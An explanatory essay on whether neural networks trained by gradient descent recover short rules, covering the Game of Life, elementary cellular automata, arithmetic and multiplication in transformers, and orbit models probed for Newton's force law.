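The rule also fits in a very small network. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the weights of one by hand. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same few weights at every position on the board. Two filters, each a 3 × 3 pattern of weights plus a constant, feed a unit that combines them. With R standing for the ReLU, the network computes

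R( R(N + c − 2) − 10 · R(N + c/10 − 3) ).

The first inner term is positive when the patch holds at least three live cells, and the second cancels it when more than three neighbours are alive. The result is 1 for cells that will live and 0 for the rest. The network has 25 weights, including those in a final layer that only sharpens this result.

### Three networks out of 64

Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 copies of this network from random weights, each on a million random boards. They counted a copy as successful only if it predicted every cell correctly, and three copies did.

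Wider networks learned the rule more often, and with three times the minimal number of filters, more than half of the copies succeeded. Predicting the board two steps ahead required twice as many layers, and no minimal network learned to predict more than one step ahead. With four times the minimal number of filters, more than half of the copies learned to predict two steps, but even 24 times the minimum was not enough to reach that rate for three, four or five steps.

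Success also depended on the signs of the starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of successful networks, flipped the sign of one weight in each and trained the networks again. About 20% failed to learn the rule, and with four to six flips, most failed. When they instead flipped one sign in the weights of networks that had already learned the rule, about 90% failed to relearn it.

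The density of live cells on the training boards also affected the success rate. At a density of 0.35, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about twice the rate at 0.40 and three times the rate at 0.30. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the best density leaves the most cells alive after a step, because training then often includes the patches that determine whether a cell lives or dies. On a board with 80% live cells, only about 1% of cells are alive one step later.

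These failures differ from those on parity, where single bits carry no information. When half the cells are alive, a cell has a 19% chance of being alive at the next step if a given neighbour is alive and a 36% chance if that neighbour is dead, so training has a clear signal from the start. When 35% of the cells are alive, the two chances are 36% and 37%, so single neighbours give almost no signal, yet minimal networks did best at this density. The signal on crowded boards may mislead a small network by pushing it towards the rule that fewer live neighbours always make a cell more likely to be alive at the next step.

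### Changing the activation function

*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) keeps the minimal layout and replaces the ReLU.

| Activation function | Networks that learned one step |
|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | 0 of 16 each |
| CELU, a ReLU with a curved negative side | 1 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU, with a small slope for negative inputs | 4 of 16 |
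| Absolute value | 8 of 16 |
| SiLU, a smooth ReLU that dips slightly below zero | 15 of 16 |
| Square | 15 of 16 |
| ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs | 124 of 128 |
| Second-degree polynomial with learned coefficients | 128 of 128 |

Squaring helps because the rule has a quadratic form. A filter with weight 2 on each neighbour, weight 1 on the centre and a constant of −6 outputs 2N + c − 6. The square of this output is 0 or 1 for cells that will live and at least 4 for all others, so one filter, followed by squaring and a single threshold, is enough to compute the rule.

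A single ReLU can't pick out a middle range, because its output never falls as its input rises. This takes two ReLU filters, one to switch the output on and a stronger one to switch it off again. Ahmed and Davis describe this as a mismatch between the activation function and a rule based on an interval.

The polynomial networks' extra parameters (34 instead of 25) don't account for the difference, because the networks that squared their inputs had the same number of parameters as the ReLU networks.

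The quadratic, however, doesn't explain all the results in the table. The absolute value of 2N + c − 6 separates the cells just as well as the square, but only half of the networks that used it succeeded. SiLU, which is shaped much like ReLU, did as well as the square. Ahmed and Davis suggest that smooth activation functions are easier to train.

The flat side of the ReLU may be another obstacle, since a unit passes on no gradient when its input sum is negative. In a separate test with a fixed slope of 0.25 on that side, 59% of 128 networks succeeded. This is a large improvement, even though the function still never decreases.

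### Lucky weights or the wrong activation function?

Springer and Kenyon interpret their results using the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. Under this hypothesis, training a large network succeeds when one of the small subnetworks inside it happens to start with good weights. Extra width would then help because a wider network contains more subnetworks, so one of them is more likely to start with good weights.

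A rough calculation is consistent with this. A network three times as wide as the minimum has six filters in its first layer, which form 15 pairs. If each pair had an independent 3-in-64 chance of success, at least one would succeed 51% of the time. The pairs share filters, so their chances aren't actually independent.

But spare width can't be necessary if 15 of 16 minimal networks succeed with square activations. The lottery account describes how ReLU networks fail but doesn't explain why good starting weights are so rare for them. The activation function may determine how rare those weights are, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

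The mismatch account, too, has trouble explaining the results with tanh. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) trained minimal networks on random boards with the same optimiser, Adam. Their tanh networks learned one step in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for ReLU, but Ahmed and Davis had no successes with tanh.

Bibin and Dereventsov used a different output layer and a different proportion of live cells (38%) from Ahmed and Davis, and they tuned the step size for each activation function. Their best step size for tanh was 30 times the one that Ahmed and Davis used throughout. The ranking in the table therefore partly reflects the training settings. ReLU's lack of successes in 16 runs could also be chance, since a true success rate of 3 in 64 would produce that result almost half the time.

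Together, the experiments favour the mismatch account over the claim that gradient descent needs spare width, though a good match depends on more than the shape of the curve. In both accounts, the success rate varies greatly even though the target and its Kolmogorov complexity stay the same.

A network that learns the rule perfectly may still be a long description of it. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson et al., 2025) used gradient descent to choose the operations in a circuit of logic gates, training it on all 512 patches. The circuit reproduced Life without error, but it had 336 active gates. Listing their operations alone takes about 1,280 bits, more than twice the length of the full table. Some of the gates may be unnecessary. In another task, drawing a checkerboard, removing the gates not connected to the output cut the circuit from 22 gates to five.

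Some other Life-like rules are also easier to represent than to learn. William Gilpin studied randomly chosen Life-like rules in 2019. According to *Generalization over different cellular automata rules* (2021), he showed that one layer with enough 3 × 3 filters, followed by several layers that combine the filters' outputs at each cell, can perfectly predict any two-state rule on 3 × 3 patches. Ahmed and Davis report that his networks needed 11 of these combining layers to learn consistently, far more than a minimal network has.

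### Short rules in one dimension

Elementary automata have a single row of cells and eight-bit rules, so they allow comparisons between rules of equal length. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) gave transformers a row of 20 cells and had them write out the next eight rows. They also calculated how many bits of information the most informative one or two cells in a neighbourhood provide about a cell's new value.

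| Rule | New value of a cell | From one cell | From two cells | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | Centre OR right, but 0 if all three cells are 1 | 0.09 | 0.75 | Learned quickly |
| 90 | Left XOR right | 0 | 1 | Learned, but more slowly with large datasets |
| 150 | Left XOR centre XOR right | 0 | 0 | Rarely learned within the training budget |

Rule 110 is easier to learn than Rules 90 and 150, even though it can carry out any computation when given a suitable starting row. Rule 90 computes the parity of two cells, and Rule 150 computes the parity of three. According to So and colleagues, Rule 110 is easier because single cells provide partial information about the output, which lets a network improve before it has learned the whole rule.

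One test of this was to train networks on Rule 90 with starting rows that had 13 to 15 ones among their 20 cells. In these rows, unlike in ordinary rows, single cells give some information about the result. With larger datasets, these networks needed far fewer updates than networks trained on ordinary rows, even though both were tested on ordinary rows.

A small random dataset can have the same effect, because it contains accidental imbalances that help early in training. These imbalances shrink as the dataset grows, which helps explain why more data slowed the learning of Rule 90.

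Gradient descent can learn Rule 150. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on it with one of the eight table entries hidden, so the networks got no feedback on their answers wherever that entry's pattern occurred. Similarity to other patterns doesn't help, because flipping any single input bit reverses the output.

Gray had the networks predict four steps in a row, feeding each step's predicted probabilities into the next, so that a wrong guess at the hidden entry caused visible errors later. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the entry. With 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs recovered it.

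This is weaker evidence of a preference for short rules than it may seem. Two consecutive steps already determine the hidden entry, so the network only had to fit the data. Training on single steps is a better test because they do not determine the entry. Gray trained networks this way with a rule on five cells, hiding 8 of its 32 entries. Those networks did no better than always guessing the most common hidden answer, while all ten networks trained on several steps succeeded.

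### Rules the network has never seen

A harder task is to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few rows and then apply it. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, drew rules at random from the 4.3 billion possible on a five-cell neighbourhood. Given ten rows from a rule absent from training, his transformers correctly predicted 96% of the cells in the next row.

A network can predict most cells of a cellular automaton correctly and still get most whole sequences wrong. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, gave networks eight frames of a Life-like automaton on an 8 × 8 grid and asked for the next eight. An answer counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. A standard convolutional network with 116,000 weights scored 100% when the rule was always Life, so a network of ordinary size can learn that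 one rule. On unseen rules, it got 96.3% of cells right but only 18.9% of whole sequences.

Four transformers of increasing size completed 25.8%, 85.6%, 37.3% and 52.7% of the sequences, so size alone didn't solve the problem. Guo and Liu then attached to each cell its 3 × 3 neighbourhood from the previous frame, which puts the rule's input next to its output. This added only 704 weights to the smallest transformer and raised its completion rate from 25.8% to 99.9%.

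Transformers can also learn to make this connection themselves. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer transformers that continued automata with unseen rules almost perfectly in one and two dimensions. The first layer gathers the states of the relevant neighbours. The second attends to earlier cells with the same neighbourhood and copies their next states.

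This procedure recovers a rule's table without finding a formula for it. It works equally well for a rule with a simple formula and for a table filled in by coin tosses, so its success doesn't depend on the Kolmogorov complexity of the individual rule. The procedure has no output to copy when a neighbourhood hasn't occurred before.

Guo and Liu tested that case with rules in which certain pairs of situations always have opposite outcomes. They withheld one situation from a pair, so the network had to find its partner and reverse the answer. Two designs that retrieve from memory once were perfect on ordinary unseen rules but scored 42.2% and 71.5% on this test. With four retrievals, both reached 99.5%, though one also needed a training loss that gave these rare cases more weight.

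### One step and many steps

A program for many steps of an automaton is hardly longer than a program for one, because it only adds a loop. For a network that must jump straight to the final board, each additional step makes the task much harder. Bibin and Dereventsov measured this with minimal networks. They compared random boards with a single board that they had designed to contain the most informative patterns, mirrored so that each pattern appears in four orientations. With Adam, the success rates were:

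| Task | ReLU, random boards | ReLU, designed board | Tanh, random boards | Tanh, designed board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 24% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| Two steps, same layers used twice | 8% | 25% | 44% | 81% |
| Two steps, separate layers | 2% | 2% | 15% | 68% |

Networks that use the same layers twice have the program's loop built in, and they did better than networks with separate layers in every column. The designed board made a large difference to tanh networks at two steps, even though it contains no information about the rule that random boards lack. At three steps or more, no minimal network succeeded with any optimiser or dataset.

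Boards several steps apart still contain enough information to identify a rule. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (Elser, 2020) treats the entries of the rule's table as unknowns and recovers them by constraint satisfaction, a search for values consistent with all the observations.

Limited depth is part of the problem for transformers. Burtsev found that they needed at least 2 layers to predict the next row, 4 to predict two rows ahead, 7 for three and 10 for four. A four-layer model that was given the rule as part of its input still got only about 75% of cells right three or four rows ahead, so its errors came from applying the rule rather than finding it.

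If a network can instead output each board before computing the next, it only needs to learn one step exactly to compute any number of steps. Guo and Liu showed the effect in a diffusion model, which produces frames by gradually removing noise. The model got 42.2% of eight-frame sequences of Life entirely right when it generated all the frames together, and 99.9% when it used the same weights but finished each frame before starting the next.

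## Do networks recover arithmetic and physical laws that fit on one line?

The rule of the Game of Life has 512 cases, so a training set can contain all of them. An arithmetic or physical law also covers inputs larger, longer or faster than any in the training set. Networks often fail to extrapolate to such inputs, even when they fit the training range almost perfectly and the law takes one line to write.

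### Two functions that agree on the training range

Many functions agree wherever there are data and differ elsewhere. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880.

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by about 1% at most. The sine is 0 at both π and 3π, but the polynomial is 0.007 at π and about 796 at 3π.

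A preference for short programs hardly helps to choose between the sine and the polynomial formed by the first five terms of its Taylor series. A program can compute the sine by adding terms until they become negligible, or the polynomial by stopping after five. The two programs differ by a few characters, and which is shorter depends on the programming language.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units on the sine between −π and π, then tested it from π to 3π. The average error, as a share of the sine's average size, was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it, which is worse than always answering zero. When they trained the network on the polynomial instead, its error outside the training range was almost the same relative to the sine, 154.3%, and was 100.5% relative to the polynomial. The network's output levelled off outside the training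 range in both cases.

A network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% outside the range. The task was easy because one of the inputs was already the answer. These inputs also restrict the network to periodic functions, and the same predictions were off by 99.8% when measured against the polynomial.

Noise can make it impossible to tell the candidates apart from data inside the range. Suppose two functions differ there by ε on average (as a root mean square), and each of n measurements has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues proved that for any method of choosing between the two, there is at least one of them that the method identifies correctly with a probability of at most

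Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, this is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. But there was no noise in the experiment with the sine, so the data could distinguish it from the polynomial. The network's failure there can't be due to noise.

### Straight lines and constants

A network's behavior outside its training range depends largely on its activation function. Far enough out in any direction, each ReLU unit stays either on or off, so the network's output follows a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly approach a linear function outside the training range, and in its experiments this happened almost immediately.

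The programs for x² and 2x are about equally short, but a ReLU network can extrapolate one much better than the other. Suppose it has learned y = x² for inputs from 0 to 2 and continues in a straight line with its slope at x = 2, which is 4. At x = 10 it predicts 36 instead of 100. Continuing in a straight line is correct for y = 2x, and ReLU networks do extrapolate linear functions well if their training data are varied enough.

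Tanh and sigmoid units level off instead. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that the output of a network built from them approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. However, a network can behave differently from its individual units. A GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is flat on one side and nearly linear on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides. One likely reason is that some of its units are flat on the left and others on the right.

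Dakhmouche and Gorji measure a function's simplicity by the number of bits needed to write down a differential equation that it satisfies. For the sine, y″ = −y is enough. A tanh network also satisfies a differential equation, but the equation's order can be as high as the number of hidden units. By this measure, a network that fits the sine can be far more complex than the sine.

They then built a network that adds subnetworks of different depths, so that its parts satisfy different equations. On the sine, the mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082. On a tanh curve, which suits the standard network, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the design improved short forecasts but made almost no difference to the longest.

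Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, replaced half of the ReLUs in each layer with units that either pass their input on unchanged or square it. The modified networks extrapolated second- and third-degree polynomials much better than ordinary ReLU networks did.

The same change also helped transformers predict the motion of colliding balls and of objects flying along parabolas, at speeds and sizes outside the training range. Ordinary transformers fitted the training data just as well but made larger errors on the new cases. A parabola is a second-degree polynomial in time, so a squaring unit suits it, much as it suited the Game of Life.

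### Addition and multiplication

Schoolbook addition needs one rule and a loop. In each column, the rule adds the two digits and the carry, writes the last digit of the result, and carries the rest. It has 200 cases, and the program for adding 1,000-digit numbers is essentially the same as the one for three-digit numbers.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) reviews the history of attempts to teach networks arithmetic. An early design called the Neural GPU learned to add and multiply binary numbers longer than those in its training data, and specialised arithmetic units followed. The best known of these, the neural arithmetic logic unit of 2018, pushes its weights towards −1, 0 or 1, so that it subtracts, ignores or adds each input. A second path does the same with the logarithms of the inputs, which turns addition into multiplication. Such a unit can work far outside its training range because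 its designers built in the operations, and training only has to select an operation and the inputs to use.

Transformers usually receive numbers as strings of digits and have to learn the operations themselves. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that transformers learn addition from the leftmost digit to the right, although the schoolbook method works from right to left, following the carries. When they multiply a long number by a single digit, they learn from both ends at once.

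This order may arise from how much a single input digit helps predict each digit of the answer. If only one of the two last digits is known, every last digit of the sum is equally likely, so adding last digits resembles parity. A single digit does help predict the leftmost digit of the sum, because if one number is large, the sum is probably large too. In multiplication, a single digit also helps predict the last digit, because the product is even if either factor is.

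Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied products of two four-digit numbers. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two factors, numbered from the right starting at zero, the running total at position k is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the position before. The last digit of this total is the answer's digit at position k, and the rest is the next carry. For 23 × 14, the running totals are 12, 12 and 3, which gives 322.

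A two-layer transformer trained only on multiplication questions and their answers got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer version did no better. The two-layer model learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one early, and the third from the right later. It never learned the four in between, which each depend on 10 to 16 products of digits. The error on those four stopped falling even though they were the only digits still producing gradients.

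Another two-layer transformer reached 100%. Bai and colleagues first trained it with the intermediate steps written out, then removed these steps a few at a time until only the question and answer were left. The network's first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the sequence. The second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer.

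The network also learned multiplication without written steps when Bai and colleagues trained it to predict the running total as an additional output. A small transformer can therefore represent the solution, and gradient descent can find it with the right guidance. Intermediate answers also helped with parity, but someone must already know the algorithm to provide them.

The format of the numbers is another obstacle. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that if the digits are laid out in two dimensions, multiplication needs only interactions between neighbouring cells, and 321 parameters are enough. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), several studies found that pretrained language models use rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers instead of a right-to-left carry procedure. But the paper's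 own small transformer formed an explicit representation of the carry when the input format was suitable.

### Models that write out the steps

Current large models do much better, because they can write out a calculation before answering. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave ten language models 100 sums of numbers with up to 1,000 digits and 120 products of numbers with up to 20. Some of the results, out of 20 problems per length, were:

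| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 20 digits | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no written steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

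The three strongest models made no mistakes in multiplication. Many of the other failures occurred because a model reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, including 17 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 18 failures on the longest sums. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made errors, they instead gave complete answers well within the limit, with between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

These errors look more like occasional slips than a failure to learn the rule. Claude Opus 5.5's results at both 300 and 1,000 digits fit the same error rate in every column, about 1 in 6,000, though this estimate is rough because there were so few errors.

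A model can also call a calculator, which gives exact answers but does the arithmetic outside the network. Mohsenvand's system keeps the arithmetic inside the network and runs only the loop in ordinary code, which shows a small model three cells of a worksheet at a time. The model outputs the digit, the carry and the next operation. It has to handle 2,446 such cases, 242 of them for addition. The base model got 12 of them right before this training and all of them afterwards.

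Since each step depends only on the three visible cells, checking the 2,446 cases guarantees correct answers for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding code is correct. A model that can read its earlier steps has no such guarantee. Mohsenvand proved that for any finite set of tests, some model of this kind passes them all and still gets a longer problem wrong. This is the same difficulty as with the sine and its polynomial, but here the inputs outside the tested range are longer numbers.

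### Accurate orbits without a force law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this with a force between bodies that is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also gets from the orbits to the force law.

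They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next bin. On held-out orbits, its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

Good predictions don't reveal what a network has learned, so Vafa and colleagues designed a test they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the network further on a small new dataset and then examined its outputs for other inputs. Many functions fit a small dataset, so these outputs show which functions the network tends to learn.

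For the orbits, they made 100 such datasets of 100 examples each. In each one, the answers were a different linear function of the system's Newtonian state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A learner that used this state would give similar answers for similar states. The transformer often failed to do this, and it often gave similar answers for very different states.

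They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not contain the distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that looked up the nearest known states, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

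The five formulas are better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that the network had learned five laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and when the predictions are inaccurate, that formula can change from sample to sample.

The comparison was also flawed because the lookup method received the planets' masses. The transformer could not infer a light planet's mass from the positions, since that mass has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. The masses are fixed within a system, so the transformer then had to account only for distance. They also tested two bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal their masses. The transformer did poorly there too, and the search returned the formula m₁/eʳ.

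They also gave three large language models from 2025 the positions from several orbits and a few force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this small test is weak evidence about current models.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They searched the trained model of Vafa and colleagues for a direction in these lists that corresponds to position. The best one explained about 86% of the variation in the true coordinate, so the network's map of space was too imprecise for it to compute a force that depends on distance.

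In a simpler task with waves in one dimension, the unexplained share fell with the number of training tokens D and rose with the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

R² is the share of the variation explained. Under this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers removed the need to learn a map, but small errors grew as the network used its own predictions as input, and the predicted planets ended up in the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to correct such errors. With the noise level tuned, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

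The networks still didn't represent forces accurately when they could see 100 past positions. Liu and colleagues searched the networks' internal activity for linear combinations that matched quantities from either theory:

| Past positions available | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it. With two, it has to work out the next position from the recent motion. For short time steps and a planet of unit mass,

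next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × force.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the force is the only part left to compute.

This formula also weakens the evidence that the network had discovered a law. Rearranged, it gives the horizontal and vertical parts of the force as linear combinations of three positions. Any network that stores those positions accurately would therefore contain both parts of the force in a form the search can find. This doesn't explain why the search also found the strength of the force, which is not a linear combination of positions.

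The task was easier than the one Vafa and colleagues had set, because every planet orbited the same sun and the force on it depended only on its position. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether their network would use the force in a new task. They also point out that their method requires knowing what to look for.

Ellipses were a correct solution for the network with 100 positions, because every orbit in these data is an exact ellipse. The same is true of the main data of Vafa and colleagues, who left out the pull between planets. Newton's law predicts such data no better than Kepler's laws do. The networks with longer contexts were more accurate many steps ahead, since fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Data with a heavy third body would distinguish the two theories, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses.

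### What the training task rewards

Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect in the board game Othello. Several kinds of network learned to continue games with legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained some of them further to output the board, the boards often contained errors but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct board. The original training had rewarded the networks for identifying legal moves, and different boards can allow the same ones.

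Zhang and colleagues offer a theory of when training would favour the true state. They assume that hidden variables generate the observations and that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree, the measure introduced earlier for Boolean functions. For a single task, a solution that first recovers the hidden variables never has a lower degree than a direct one, so the preference for low degree doesn't favour recovering them. With many tasks, recovering the variables can lower the total degree because all the tasks share them.

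They proved that as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution recovers the hidden variables exactly, except for their order and sign. The proof requires tasks that are simple in terms of those variables to occur more often than they would if all tasks were equally likely. Repeatedly predicting the next position in an orbit is arguably closer to a single task, which would fit the results of Vafa and colleagues.

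The theorem assumes a learner that always minimises degree, but gradient descent only tends towards low degree. Zhang and colleagues also describe degree as an approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. The approximation is poor for parity, which has the highest possible degree even though a one-line program can compute it.

### Learner, input format or data

The failures have different causes, and some experiments can separate them. Kepler's third law gives the length of a planet's year, T, from its distance a and the mass M of its star. In suitable units,

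T = a^1.5 / M^0.5.

Aguilar and colleagues used 1,881 real planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth-Sun distance, and tested the predictions on 481 planets farther out. Taking logarithms turns the law into a linear equation.

| Inputs | Learner | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and M | Network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a and log M | Network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
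| log a and log M | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Linear regression recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. The better input format alone helped the network only a little, so most of its remaining error comes from the learner. But linear regression did well because someone had chosen logarithms and a linear model, which together assume a power law.

Training can also fail when the network is able to represent the right format. In another experiment, each position in a sequence had a label, and the labels repeated with a fixed period. Networks that received a sine and a cosine with the same period had an average error of 0.2% or less at positions beyond the training range. When the networks had to learn the frequency themselves, gradient descent did not reliably find the right one, even though they could represent it.

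The failure on four-digit multiplication also comes mainly from the learner, since the same kind of small transformer can represent the solution, and the questions and answers contain enough information to determine it. The failure on orbits comes more from the format and the data. The bins hid the distances, and nothing in the simulations favored learning forces over ellipses.

A few observations from outside the usual range can be more useful than many from inside it. Aguilar and colleagues had a program choose among periodic, polynomial and unmodified inputs for learning the sine function. The program chose the periodic inputs in 81.3% of 300 trials when it compared the options on held-out data from inside the training range, and every time when it compared them on data from a narrow strip just beyond that range.

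## Are physical mechanisms smooth enough for gradient descent to favour them?

A preference for smooth functions could still lead gradient descent to causal mechanisms if most mechanisms are smooth. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give a physical argument in favour of this possibility. They ask how networks with only thousands or millions of weights can classify pictures, when a full table of answers would have more entries than the universe has atoms. They answer that the laws of physics produce only a tiny fraction of all possible datasets, and that networks can represent much the same fraction with few weights.

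### The argument from physics

Lin and colleagues describe a system by its Hamiltonian, H(x) = −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the state x. In physics, H is usually a polynomial of low degree, between 2 and 4. It is also local, because things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and symmetric, because the same law holds everywhere.

Their example is air pressure recorded by a microphone at n moments. For n = 1,000, a general quadratic H has 501,501 coefficients. That number falls to a few thousand if only neighbouring moments interact, and to three if the law is also the same at every moment.

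Networks can compute such polynomials because four hidden units can multiply two numbers. For a smooth activation function σ that curves at zero,

uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / 4σ″(0)

when u and v are small. A whole polynomial takes slightly more than four units per multiplication.

The last part of the argument is hierarchy. Complicated things in nature form in simple steps, from particles to atoms to molecules, and a deep network can undo these steps one at a time.

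### From small networks to trained ones

The argument covers what a network can represent and how many units it needs. Lin and colleagues explicitly leave out how quickly training finds the weights, but a function that needs few units can still be hard to learn. Written as a product, the parity of 30 bits takes only 29 multiplications, or about 120 units, yet training often fails on it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) similarly argues that the real question is how networks find the functions that work, which depends on the statistics of the data.

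Low degree helps training, as the parities of a few bits showed. Locality helps less reliably, since minimal ReLU networks rarely learned the local rule of the Game of Life. Symmetry helps mainly when the designer builds it into the architecture, as in a convolutional network.

A law's degree also depends on the variables it is written in. The energy of two planets contains 1/r, where r is the distance between them, and this is not a polynomial in their positions. The same energy is quadratic in the gravitational field. Lin and colleagues concede that observing only generic functions of the underlying variables usually gives "a mess". This is a serious limitation, because a learner often has no access to the variables in which a law is simple.

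### One step or twenty

A low-degree law can produce high-degree behaviour when it acts repeatedly. The logistic map,

f(x) = 4x(1 − x),

turns a number between 0 and 1 into another. One step is a quadratic with a single peak. Two steps give 16x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)², which has degree 4 and two peaks. In general, k steps give a polynomial of degree 2ᵏ with 2ᵏ⁻¹ peaks. As with cellular automata, the program hardly grows, since writing the number k takes only about log₂ k bits.

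| Steps | Bits to write the number of steps | Degree | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 20 | 5 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

If x = sin²θ, one step gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so every step doubles the frequency. If training time grew with the square of the frequency, as Basri and colleagues found for sine waves, each extra step would quadruple the training time, and ten extra steps would multiply it by about a million. A learner that only fills the gaps between examples would also need examples on most of the peaks, which means roughly half a million examples for 20 steps.

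Another choice of variables removes this difficulty. Let θ = πt and write t in binary. Doubling t shifts its digits one place to the left, and we can drop the whole-number part because it doesn't affect x. To predict 20 steps ahead, a network that receives the digits of t only has to read from the 21st digit on. But each step uses up one digit of the measurement. If the data determine only the first ten digits, no method can predict more than about ten steps ahead.

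If each state produces the next, the causal mechanism is the quadratic, and the 20-step map summarises 20 causal events. Similarly, many physical laws are differential equations that relate a state to its immediate rate of change. The mechanism is therefore often the smooth version, and closely spaced observations give a network a better chance of finding it. If the observations are too close together, though, measurement noise hides the change from one to the next.

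### Collisions and other jumps

Some mechanisms produce jumps even over short steps. Shock waves are an example. In the equation

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0,

each part of a wave moves at a speed equal to its height u. If the wave starts as sin x, the high parts catch up with the low ones at time 1, and the wave develops a jump. The law is short and quadratic, but its solutions do not stay smooth.

The effect on learning has been easier to isolate for rigid contact. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) simulated a ten-centimetre cube falling and rolling like a die on a floor that acts roughly like a damped spring. They compared floor stiffnesses of 100, 300 and 2,500. Changing the stiffness hardly affects the length of the program. The cube sank 40 mm into the softest floor and 12 mm into the hardest, so even the hardest was much softer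 than most real floors.

Parmar and colleagues trained networks to predict the cube's next velocity from its last 16 states. Noise makes hard collisions difficult for any method to predict, so they also ran the exact simulator from the same noisy data. The simulator's error was 26 times as large on the hard floor as on the soft one, but noise explained only about half of the networks' training error there.

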